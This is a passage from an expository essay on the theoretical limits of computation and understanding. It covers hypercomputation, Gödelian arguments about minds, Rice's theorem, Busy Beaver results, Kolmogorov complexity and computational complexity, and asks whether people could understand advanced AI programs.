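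Müller lists the infinities that different designs for hypercomputers require, including infinite memory, infinitely small parts, infinitely fast movement, infinitely precise measurements and the survival of infinite energies. He adds that rejecting designs one by one never shows that a cleverer one is impossible, so he looks for a general objection based on cause and effect. For a machine to count as computing that P never halts, its final answer has to be an effect of all the infinitely many steps at which P failed to halt. A law that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes would forbid the accelerating machine that writes the digits of π into a single square, but it would also forbid the machine that computes whether P halts.

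In the black hole design, a computer that reported every digit of π would have to send infinitely many signals, and receiving them would take unlimited energy, whereas a computer that reports on P sends at most one signal. This possible way of telling the two apart is specific to the design, which still has other problems, but it suggests that Müller's puzzle about π is a weak basis for ruling out every hypercomputer.

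### What tests could show

Suppose someone claims that a box computes the halting function. As Davis argued about uncomputable sequences, no finite record of its answers could prove this. If the record covered a million programs, an ordinary program could give the same answers by looking them up in a table of a million bits.

In fact, 20 bits would be enough, because they can record how many of the million programs halt. Given that number, a program can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. This might take longer than the age of the universe, so a box that gave a million correct answers quickly would still be astonishing.

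Testers could check some of the box's answers. Running a program can confirm the answer "halts", but only a proof could confirm "never halts". If the box kept correctly answering problems that mathematicians settled only later, that would suggest it was doing something extraordinary, but it would not show that the box is also right about programs nobody has tested.

The case for hypercomputation would therefore have to rest on a physical theory that explained how the box worked. Every general law goes beyond the observations that support it, but this theory would also have to be right about something infinite, such as the exact value of a constant or an endless orbit, which finite measurements cannot check directly. The physical thesis would also remain unproven no matter how many searches failed to find a hypercomputer.

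The same problem arises for people. Mathematicians produce a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, so nobody could show from their work that human minds exceed Turing machines. People who believe that minds exceed Turing machines have mostly argued from logic.

### The Gödelian argument

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, in which a machine can check every step. A Turing machine can therefore list all the theorems. In 1931, Gödel showed that every such system F that includes basic arithmetic has an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove G, so G is true. His second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

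Turing discussed the "mathematical objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. For any machine, there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all, and people may feel superior when they see this. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of similar limits. People often give wrong answers too, and someone who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them, since there might be a cleverer one.

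The philosopher John Lucas turned the objection into a full argument in 1961. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) gives his conclusion, that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. Penrose defended similar arguments in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In a standard form, the reasoning goes:

1. Suppose that a Turing machine can list exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician could ever prove. Then there is a formal system F with just those theorems.
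2. The mathematician knows that her own reasoning is consistent, so she knows that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, then G is true and F does not prove it.
4. The mathematician understands Gödel's theorem, so she can conclude that G is true.
5. She has therefore proved something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step. So no Turing machine can list what she could prove.

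Hardly anyone disputes step 3, and F can also prove "if F is consistent, then G". The mathematician knows more than the machine only at step 2, where she knows that F is consistent rather than assuming it. To know this, she needs to know both that she never contradicts herself and that F is the system that describes her.

Savelyev shows the difficulty in a short dialogue. An experimenter tells a mathematician that machine T produces exactly the statements he produces. The mathematician answers that he is sound, meaning that whatever he asserts is true, so T must be sound too, and its Gödel sentence must be true. The experimenter asks whether the mathematician asserts that sentence. He cannot, because to know that T is sound he would have to know that T produces the same statements he does, and he has only the experimenter's word for that.

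*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the argument as the claim that insightful people can see that many formal systems are consistent, and so know something about almost any given system that the system cannot prove. But the argument requires a mathematician to see that one particular system is consistent, the one that captures everything she could ever prove, and it might be far too long for her to read. Experts have also been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902. Church published a system in the 1930s that two of his students, Kleene and J. B. Rosser, proved inconsistent.

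Penrose's 1994 version tries to avoid requiring that the mathematician know which machine she is. She only supposes that she is F. Since she believes she is sound, she accepts that F together with the statement "I am F" forms a sound system, F′, and concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ should include everything she can conclude on this supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so the supposition must be false. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the fault lies in assuming that she knows she is sound. He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not a machine could reproduce her reasoning.

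Davis also rejected Penrose's claims. According to *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of his work, he was convinced that human brains cannot get round incompleteness, but he also thought that Gödel's theorem had "nothing decisive to contribute" to the discussion. That seems right about the theorem itself, which shows that certain assumptions about the mind cannot all be true but does not show which to give up. A more recent paper on the limits of AI, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), draws on Gödel's and Turing's results but explicitly does not try to show a gap between people and machines.

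*Provability of Consistency* (2026) instead disputes the argument's claim that machines cannot verify their own consistency. It accepts that the standard system of arithmetic cannot prove the single sentence that logicians use to express its consistency. But it contends that this sentence is stronger than consistency requires, and that the system can verify its consistency in another form. Roughly, the system proves that a certain procedure will take any derivation in arithmetic and produce a proof that the derivation does not end in a contradiction. It is debatable whether this counts as proving consistency. In any case, a system's proof of its own consistency is weak evidence, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, and a mathematician's assurance that her own reasoning is consistent may be weak evidence for the same reason.

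### What would follow if the argument were sound

If Lucas and Penrose were right, an AI on an ordinary computer would fall short of the human mind in at least one respect. The universality argument assumes that people and machines have the same computational power, so it and the Lucas–Penrose argument do not support each other. Penrose's conclusion would also contradict premise 4. If brains are physical and do something that no Turing machine can do, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false, and an engineer might one day build a device that uses the same process.

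Even if the human mind goes beyond Turing machines, it would not follow that people could understand every program. Someone who can see that Gödel sentences are true might still be unable to make sense of a program with a billion lines.

Penrose accepts that his view requires new physics, because standard quantum theory does not go beyond Turing machines. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain uses an uncomputable form of quantum collapse in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the relevant brain processes take at least a thousandth of a second. Muraleedharan objects in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind* (2022) that this calculation does not completely rule out quantum effects in the brain. The paper's proof is unsound, however,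 because it assumes that a person could pick a whole number with every number equally likely, which is mathematically impossible.

### Gödel's disjunction and minds that make mistakes

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems. He held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human mind could ever solve, or both. This is because if a consistent machine F captured everything people could prove, the question of whether F is consistent could be rewritten as a problem about equations that people could never solve. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not claim to have proved it.

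Gödel's disjunction raises a difficulty for the view that humans are simply universal Turing machines. If that view is right and human reasoning is consistent, there are questions in arithmetic that humans can never settle. One is equivalent to whether F, the formal system that captures human mathematical reasoning, is consistent. Another machine that had F's consistency as an extra axiom could derive the answer immediately. It is a further question whether that machine would know the answer or would just have been lucky in its axioms. Either way, two reasoners can differ in what they can prove even if neither can do more than a Turing machine.

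Gödel's disjunction is about an idealised person with unlimited time, since everything a real person writes in a lifetime would fit into a lookup table. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), another paper by Savelyev, points out that the idealisation can itself introduce something uncomputable. For example, each stage of the work of Putnam's machines is computable, but the answers they settle on in the limit need not be.

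Real mathematicians withdraw mistakes, so a more lifelike model of them is a machine that can retract its statements, where only those it never retracts count as final. In *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020), Savelyev extends Gödel's results to machines of this kind. If such a machine is consistent in a suitable sense, it cannot prove that it is. He acknowledges that incompleteness has no bearing on human intelligence unless we assume that human reasoning is sound or consistent. Allowing for retractions makes this assumption more believable, but nobody knows whether the statements mathematicians would never retract are consistent.

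His 2018 paper attempts an argument that does not rely on Gödel's theorem. In its thought experiment, a subject sits in an isolated room with a computer. An experimenter claims to have a program that predicts exactly what the subject and the computer will do, and gives the subject its code. The subject has to print a whole number, and he goes free if he can show that the prediction is wrong. Before printing the number, he may run one computation, which must be equivalent to the prediction program's own run.

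If Savelyev's subject runs the whole prediction program, planning to add 1 to its result, it may simulate itself forever, because it has to predict what he will do after running it. He reasons that if the program gave him a number x, he would print x + 1 and the prediction would be wrong. So if the experimenter is right, he must end up waiting for a result that never comes. He therefore runs only the part of the program that predicts what he prints after such a wait, and adds 1 to that prediction.

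If this part takes more than a second, he immediately prints an arbitrary number. If the computer is ten billion times as fast as his own thinking, the program would then have predicted a delay of more than three centuries, so it gets the timing wrong instead. Savelyev concludes that a person who behaves like this cannot be both computable and sound, where "sound" means only that the computation he picks is equivalent to the full prediction.

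But a robot with an ordinary program could follow the same plan. Savelyev's theorem implies that the robot would be unsound, and the proof doesn't show that a person would be any different. Savelyev answers that people's belief in their own soundness rests on all of their conscious experience, and that we trust mathematics with our lives. This is a good reason to trust well-tested mathematics, but not to believe that anyone is infallible about a program that models their own behaviour.

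### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue on different grounds that computers will never have general intelligence. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they claimed that no Turing machine can master open-ended human dialogue, and they developed the argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that a computer needs a mathematical model of whatever it is to reproduce, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system like the brain, in which many interacting processes keep changing with their surroundings.

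Landgrebe and Smith base much of their case on non-ergodic processes, in which an average over many cases does not show what happens in one case over time. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected amount grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, the average across all possible players is about 130 times the stake, while a player with equally many wins and losses has about half a percent of it left. Machine learning relies on future data resembling past data, and Landgrebe and Smith think this never happens in human life.

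They do not claim that the brain hypercomputes, although people sometimes group them with Penrose. In their 2026 paper they say they do not regard a complex system's behaviour as uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. They object to simulating a brain because nobody could specify the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, or of the surroundings with which they exchange energy. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reads them as making the stronger claim that our brains are not computers.

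They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. But a person's brain also follows only one course, and people cope with their surroundings without predicting them perfectly. A machine that coped equally well would be as intelligent as a person.

In a related reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody yet knows how to model complex systems. They compare their result to the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, but offer no proof of that kind. On future mathematics, they cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary breakthrough impossible. Rapaport points out that people before Newton could not have imagined calculus.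 He also denies that AI researchers need to copy the brain exactly, since they usually aim for a good enough reproduction of what it does.

In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith also challenged the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. They cited an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 hard problems from one widely used programming test. They accepted that flawed tests do not show that machines lack the tested abilities, so this criticism adds little to their claim of impossibility.

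Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the human mind can ever create mathematics that captures a complex system as a whole, and they count all organisms and much of inanimate nature as complex. If they are right, there are already many things that people cannot fully model. Supporters of the universality argument would not welcome this implication, because none of those things has to compute anything beyond a Turing machine. An AI that kept changing as it interacted with people might be another thing that people cannot fully model.

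## What proofs show about the limits of understanding ordinary programs

A brain is hard to predict partly because nobody can measure its exact state. But an observer can know every rule of a program and its complete starting state, and still be unable to work out what it will do. The halting problem is the best-known example, and most other questions about programs are no easier.

### Rice's theorem

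In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. It concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as "returns 0 for every input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no Turing machine can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could recognise every program that returns 0 for all inputs. To find out whether some program P halts on an input x, write a new program R that does the following with any input y:

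1. Run P on x and throw away the result.
2. Return 0.

If P halts on x, then R always gets to the second line and returns 0 whatever y is. If P runs for ever, R never returns anything. The checker's verdict on R would therefore reveal whether P halts, and no program can find that out for every P. For a different property, replace the second line with "do whatever program A would do with y", where A has the property. (If programs that never return anything have the property, choose an A that lacks it and read the verdict the other way round.)

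The theorem covers only what a program computes, so a checker can count a program's lines or find out whether it is still running after a thousand steps.

An obvious safety check for a self-modifying AI is whether the new version does the same job as the old one. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can answer this correctly for every possible new version, even if the old version only ever returned 0. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids the difficulty by making only rewrites that it can prove useful. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses similar reasoning to show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will cause harm.

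### Five states

The Busy Beaver problem gives a rough idea of how complicated a program has to be before people have trouble with it, which Rice's theorem does not. Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962, and Wiedermann used it in his argument against superintelligence. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

Experts have been too pessimistic about this problem. In 1963, Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published its solution in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe the proof that an online collaboration completed in 2024. The value is 47,176,870, and this is the whole rule table of the winning machine:

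| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, go to B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, left, go to A |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. A modern computer can run it easily, but it was hard to show that every five-state machine that runs for longer never halts.

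There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. The collaboration cut the number to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and rules that are never used. Its members then wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt. Most deciders look for a collection of situations that includes the machine's starting point, contains no halting situation, and cannot be left once entered. If such a collection exists, the machine runs for ever.

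All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than 10²⁵ times the age of the universe. Nobody designed this behaviour, which comes from a table no bigger than the one above.

A contributor known only as mxdys wrote the final proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. According to BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the proof into the language of another proof checker, Lean, and the translation was complete by the end of the month.

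### Six states

A similar reduction leaves about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 that nobody had settled, counting equivalent machines once. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of exponents of 10 whose height is given by a second such tower. The second tower's height is given by a third, which is about eight tens high.

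One unsettled machine, Antihydra, does something that a child could check with a calculator. Start with 8. If the number is even, multiply it by 3/2. If it is odd, multiply it by 3, subtract 1 and halve the result. This gives

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, …

Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point in this sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up as randomly as coin flips, the probability of this has more than 224 million zeros after the decimal point, according to Blanchard and colleagues. But nobody has proved that this never happens, and the rule resembles the Collatz conjecture, a simple-looking problem about repeated arithmetic that mathematicians have been unable to solve for decades.

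Researchers nevertheless understand Antihydra very well. They know its complete rules, can briefly describe what those rules do, and have good reason to expect that it never stops, though they haven't proved it. People can therefore understand a program even when they can't prove whether it will stop.

AI systems have run into the same difficulty. A news report on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built around the language model Gemini. The system found exact rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and proved them in Lean. Each rule covers many steps of computation at once. No one yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

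### A program that set theory cannot settle

Someone may yet find a proof that settles whether Antihydra halts. For some larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to provide such a proof. Most mathematicians work within Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, usually with an extra axiom that makes no difference here. A programmer can write a machine that checks every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this machine runs for ever.

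*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented a machine of this general kind with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives 432 as the record for the fewest states in August 2025, and the record fell to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 in October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to write a computer-checked proof about it. The machine's rule table would fit into roughly half a kilobyte.

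If ZF proves only truths, it cannot prove the value of S(215). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot prove even the value of S(20).

This limit applies to a particular set of axioms. Someone who accepts stronger axioms, from which the consistency of ZF follows, can prove that the machine never halts. The machine is also easy to understand in the ordinary sense, since everyone who works on it knows what it searches for.

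### Short programs with deep results

The bound on closed programs, which receive nothing from outside, uses a measure usually called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because very few such records can be printed by a much shorter program.

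Random noise is as complex as anything can be by this measure, so the measure is a poor guide to how much work or structure an object contains. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, roughly the number of steps the shortest program for x takes to print it. His definition also allows programs a few bits longer than the shortest, so that a trivial saving in length cannot change the depth drastically. The coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program already contains them and only has to copy them out. A million zeros are shallow too. A program that counts to a trillion and then prints 7 is slow, but 7 is not deep, because another short program prints it immediately.

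The table that records which of a million programs halt is an example of depth. A short program can reconstruct it from 20 bits, but only by waiting for the slowest of the halting programs to finish. Getting the table sooner requires starting with more of it. A program that contains the whole table can print it quickly, but that program may be up to a million bits long. Bennett proved that tables of this kind are deep if they cover enough programs.

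A self-modifying program could reach a deep state in the same way. Someone with only the original text could not calculate that state without an enormous amount of computing, however clever they were. But someone with a copy of the AI's memory already has the state and does not need to repeat its history, just as biologists can study living animals without rerunning evolution. Depth is therefore mainly an obstacle to prediction, and whether people can understand a deep state once they have it is a separate question.

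### Why powerful predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) studies programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A program "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that a program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof starts with any predictor p and the contrary sequence from Hall's discussion of learning, in which every digit is the opposite of p's prediction. The program that generates this sequence needs only c more bits than p, where c is a fixed number. Since p never learns the sequence, the sequence must be more complex than anything p is guaranteed to learn. So

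n < K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c.

Legg then shows that there is a limit to how powerful people can prove such predictors to be. Suppose a set of axioms that proves only truths could prove, for some very large n, that a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one like this, and print p. The program needs the axioms, a few instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. But p has a complexity of about n or more, so no program that short can print it, and no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, these proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000 bits. He concludes that building very general predictors has to become mainly an experimental activity.

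However, complexity in this sense means length, and a long program can have a simple design. Legg describes a predictor that is nearly as short as his theorem allows. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced enough digits, then takes its prediction from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Here h is the number of those programs that never stop producing digits. Anyone can follow this recipe. Almost all of the predictor's complexity is in h, which nobody has a general method of calculating.

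The sequences that make complexity necessary are also very unusual. Legg proves that one simple but impractically slow predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. Any sequence this predictor cannot learn must have infinitely many digits that take at least 2ⁿ steps, and no real computer could run even 2¹⁰⁰ steps. He notes that similar results hold for complexity measures that account for running time. Even so, the theorem is about learning every sequence up to some level of complexity, and an AI could predict far better than people without doing that.

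### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensible AI

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues more directly that people will be unable to understand advanced AI. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. He claims that some decisions of a superintelligent system will be unexplainable even in principle.

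His main example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. Mentioning only the two most important facts would make the explanation clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a compressed copy of the model and its data, some decisions will have no accurate explanation shorter than the original.

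The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that some strings are incompressible. A trained network is far from a random string, because it has learned regularities in its data. An incompressible string can also be easy to understand, as a record of ten coin tosses usually is. And Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy would rule out most scientific explanations. Explaining an apple's fall by gravity, for example, leaves out every air current that touched it. His example does make a practical point, since a rejected applicant may need exactly the facts that a simple explanation leaves out.

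A child who knows how one mechanical dial passes a 1 to the next understands a whole row of dials, even a row long enough to have more possible states than any brain. This counts against another of his arguments, that a human mind can never fully understand a mind with many more possible states because its own number of states is finite.

Yampolskiy also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some decisions have no explanation. He maps decisions onto mathematical statements and explanations onto proofs, and some true statements have no proof. But he confuses why a system made a decision with whether the decision was right. If a program on a digital computer has reached a decision, it did so in finitely many steps, and a record of those steps proves that it would decide as it did. Gödel's theorem could at most rule out a proof that the decision was correct. Yampolskiy concedes that his mapping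 may not preserve meaning, and if it doesn't, the analogy gives his conclusion little support.

His most plausible claim is the weaker one that people will fail "in practice" to comprehend some explanations they could comprehend in theory, given infinite time. He adds that this would be true even if advanced AI never achieved hypercomputation. A supporter of the universality argument could agree with him on this point.

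### Whether people could fully understand themselves

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, asks whether human cognition could ever fully comprehend its own input and output. He takes his test of understanding from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that people don't really understand something until they can teach it to a computer. Training a machine-learning system to do a task is not enough to pass the test, since the programmers may be using training because they cannot write down how to do the task.

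Charlesworth treats a person as a function from questions to answers, where only the first answer to each question counts. His theorem is that at least one of these claims is true of any person:

- no Turing machine can reproduce all of the person's answers;
- there is a particular program such that the person cannot correctly answer whether it halts.

Suppose a program M reproduces all of Ann's answers. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a programmer can write a program D that uses its own text to run M on the question of whether D halts. D then loops forever if M outputs yes, and halts if M outputs no. Ann gives the same answers as M, so either answer she gives about D is wrong. If she never answers, M never produces an output, so D runs forever and Ann has failed to say that it doesn't halt.

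Unlike the Gödelian argument, the theorem does not assume that Ann is consistent, so it holds however many mistakes she makes. It also applies to any finite group of people and to any AI. Charlesworth concludes that no person or group can fully comprehend itself. Either no program can reproduce Ann's answers, in which case she fails Knuth's test, or one can, and there is a truth about a closely related program that she cannot master.

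The theorem is sound, but his interpretation depends heavily on the word "fully". Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will your first answer to this question be no?" If she says no, she is wrong, and if she says yes, she is wrong too. A colleague who knew what she would say could easily give the correct answer. Ann understands the question and can see exactly why both of her answers fail, but she can't give the right one. The same may be true of D.

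Charlesworth applies his theorem to an AI that exactly simulates a group of people, and concludes that the group could not master an understanding of it. The theorem does not prove that people couldn't understand an AI superior to themselves, though he thinks it might be unsurprising if they couldn't. A superior AI would also be unable to correctly answer the question about its own version of D, but a person who had seen its answer could.

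### Why these limits do not separate people from machines

Like the proof about the halting problem, Rice's theorem rules out only methods that work for every program, and people may still be able to analyse any particular program. Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates* similarly notes that no single algorithm gives all the values of the Busy Beaver function, but that people can still hope to find specific ones. The proof of the five-state value settled more than 181 million cases without a universal method.

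Some long-open cases have also been settled. Programmers had built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, is false. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude's help, and the organisation that develops Lean checked the proof and expressed full confidence in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. If the proof is correct, the machine runs for ever.

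Engineers can also write programs that are easy to check, or refuse to run a program unless somebody proves that it is safe. If an AI rewrote itself without such proofs, neither people nor the AI would have a general method for finding out what its successor would do.

AI systems may still get further than people on particular cases. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September reports a clear rise in the number of six-state machines solved that month and cites the growing use of AI as a large factor. The difference between AI systems and people here is how quickly they find proofs, and it could become very large. But neither a person with a pencil nor an AI on an ordinary computer can solve the halting problem in general.

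A program therefore does not need hypercomputation to be unpredictable, even to someone with unlimited time and paper. This does not refute premise 3 of the universality argument, because the theorems do not show that a machine could understand anything a person could not.

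## Carrying out a computation by hand and understanding it

Premise 2 of the universality argument is that a person with enough patience and paper can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Premise 3 is that anyone who can carry out a computation can come to understand it. Turing himself once did a computer's work by hand in a game of chess.

### Turing's paper chess

In 1948, Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote a chess program that no existing computer could run. The program gave points for pieces, from 1 for a pawn to 10 for a queen, and for features of the position, such as how many moves each piece could make. It looked a few moves ahead, followed captures until no more were immediately possible, and chose the move with the best score. In 1952, Turing worked through the program on paper in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie, who won in 29 moves.

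In *Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"* (2017), the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, give two figures for how long Turing took over a move. One is more than half an hour, and the other is fifteen to twenty minutes. A modern computer makes the same calculation in less than five milliseconds, so even at fifteen minutes a move, Turing was about 180,000 times slower.

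Turing also made mistakes. When ChessBase turned the rules into a working program in 2004, its moves differed from Turing's in ten places, according to the article. (The annotated game in Friedel and Kasparov (2017), the version on ChessBase's website, marks eleven.) The programmers spent weeks looking for their error. Then Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, told them to look for the bug in Turing, who "did not care about details". Champernowne suspected that they had been "a bit slapdash" because the arithmetic was tedious.

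Turing's play differs from the reconstructed program's on the first move, when he moved his king's pawn two squares. The program gives this 0.2 points more than moving the pawn one square, but it also deducts about 0.4 points more for exposing the king, so the shorter move scores higher. Mathias Feist, who wrote the ChessBase version, thinks that Turing saw as a chess player that the shorter move was pointless and never calculated its score. If the reconstruction is right, Turing didn't know how his program would open a game, even though he had written every rule. His last move lost the queen, whereas the reconstructed program would have moved a rook, so the blunder may have been Turing's rather than the program's.

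### One token by hand

Current AI systems do far more arithmetic. Mistral Large 4, a language model that Mistral AI released in October 2026, uses 49 billion parameters, the numbers set by training, to produce each token. A common rule of thumb allows two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. At five seconds an operation:

49 billion × 2 = 98 billion operations,

98 billion × 5 seconds = 490 billion seconds, or about 15,500 years.

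This estimate assumes a person who never sleeps, never makes a mistake and always has the right numbers to hand. Five seconds is quick for multiplying numbers with several digits, and the estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Working eight hours a day would triple the time. Even without breaks, a reply of 200 tokens would take about three million years.

In 80 years of continuous work, one person could do about 500 million operations, roughly half a percent of the 98 billion needed for one token. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work and never had to wait for each other's results, they could produce a token in about a minute, but each person would see only about a dozen of the operations.

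A person who made one slip in every million operations would make 98,000 slips per token. Neural networks can usually tolerate small rounding errors, but some misplaced decimal points would probably matter.

None of this refutes Premise 2, because the premise allows unlimited time and assumes no mistakes. But very little follows from it about what people could do with a real AI.

### Ranks within the computable

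Extra speed doesn't let a computer compute any functions that a slower one couldn't compute given as long as it needs. When time is limited, though, some machines can solve problems that others cannot. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a Turing machine with enough extra time can solve problems that no Turing machine can solve with less. This result is called the time hierarchy theorem, and "time" here means how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

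The proof is a version of the halting argument with a time limit. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program P, runs P on that text for at most n² steps, and outputs the opposite of P's answer, or "no" if P hasn't answered by then. Any program that always answers within n² steps gives a different answer from D when the input is its own text, so no such program can compute what D computes. D needs more than n² steps because it has to interpret P and count its steps, but n⁴ steps are enough for long inputs. Cook and Reckhow's result about problems that can be solved in n³ steps but not in n² is a sharper theorem of the same type for their machines. A similar theorem holds for memory.

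There are therefore infinitely many ranks of problem-solving power below the Turing limit. The theorem doesn't imply that a faster AI has a higher rank than a person, since running a million times faster leaves the growth rate of the running time unchanged. If a problem takes n² steps for an input of length n, a machine a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times as long in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the input can be only about 20 symbols longer, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

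Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory computations need. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that time and memory matter more to philosophy than computability does. Almost every problem that people want to solve is computable, and the time and memory needed can differ so much that the difference amounts to one of kind. Aaronson compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible book of that length.

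One of his examples is Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Church and Turing had shown that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel asked about proofs of at most n symbols. Whether a statement has such a proof is computable, since a program can try every string of up to n symbols, but for n = 1,000 the search would take longer than the stars will last. Gödel noted that a fast method would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. Whether a fast method exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, and most complexity theorists expect that none does.

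In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) give a more everyday example, choosing 100 of 400 philosophers for conference rooms when some refuse to share with others. They estimate that there are about 3 × 10²⁷ possible selections, enough to keep a supercomputer busy for decades. The correct figure is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, so trying them all would take vastly longer than they say. This strengthens their point that a computable problem may be unsolvable in the real world.

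Aaronson also shows that computability alone can settle little about minds. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply for each, would be finite, so some program could in theory contain it, although the table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe. Anyone who claims that no program could pass for a human in conversation therefore has to base the claim on the resources a program would need. The universality argument reaches the opposite conclusion, that people and machines are equal, only by ignoring the differences in their resources.

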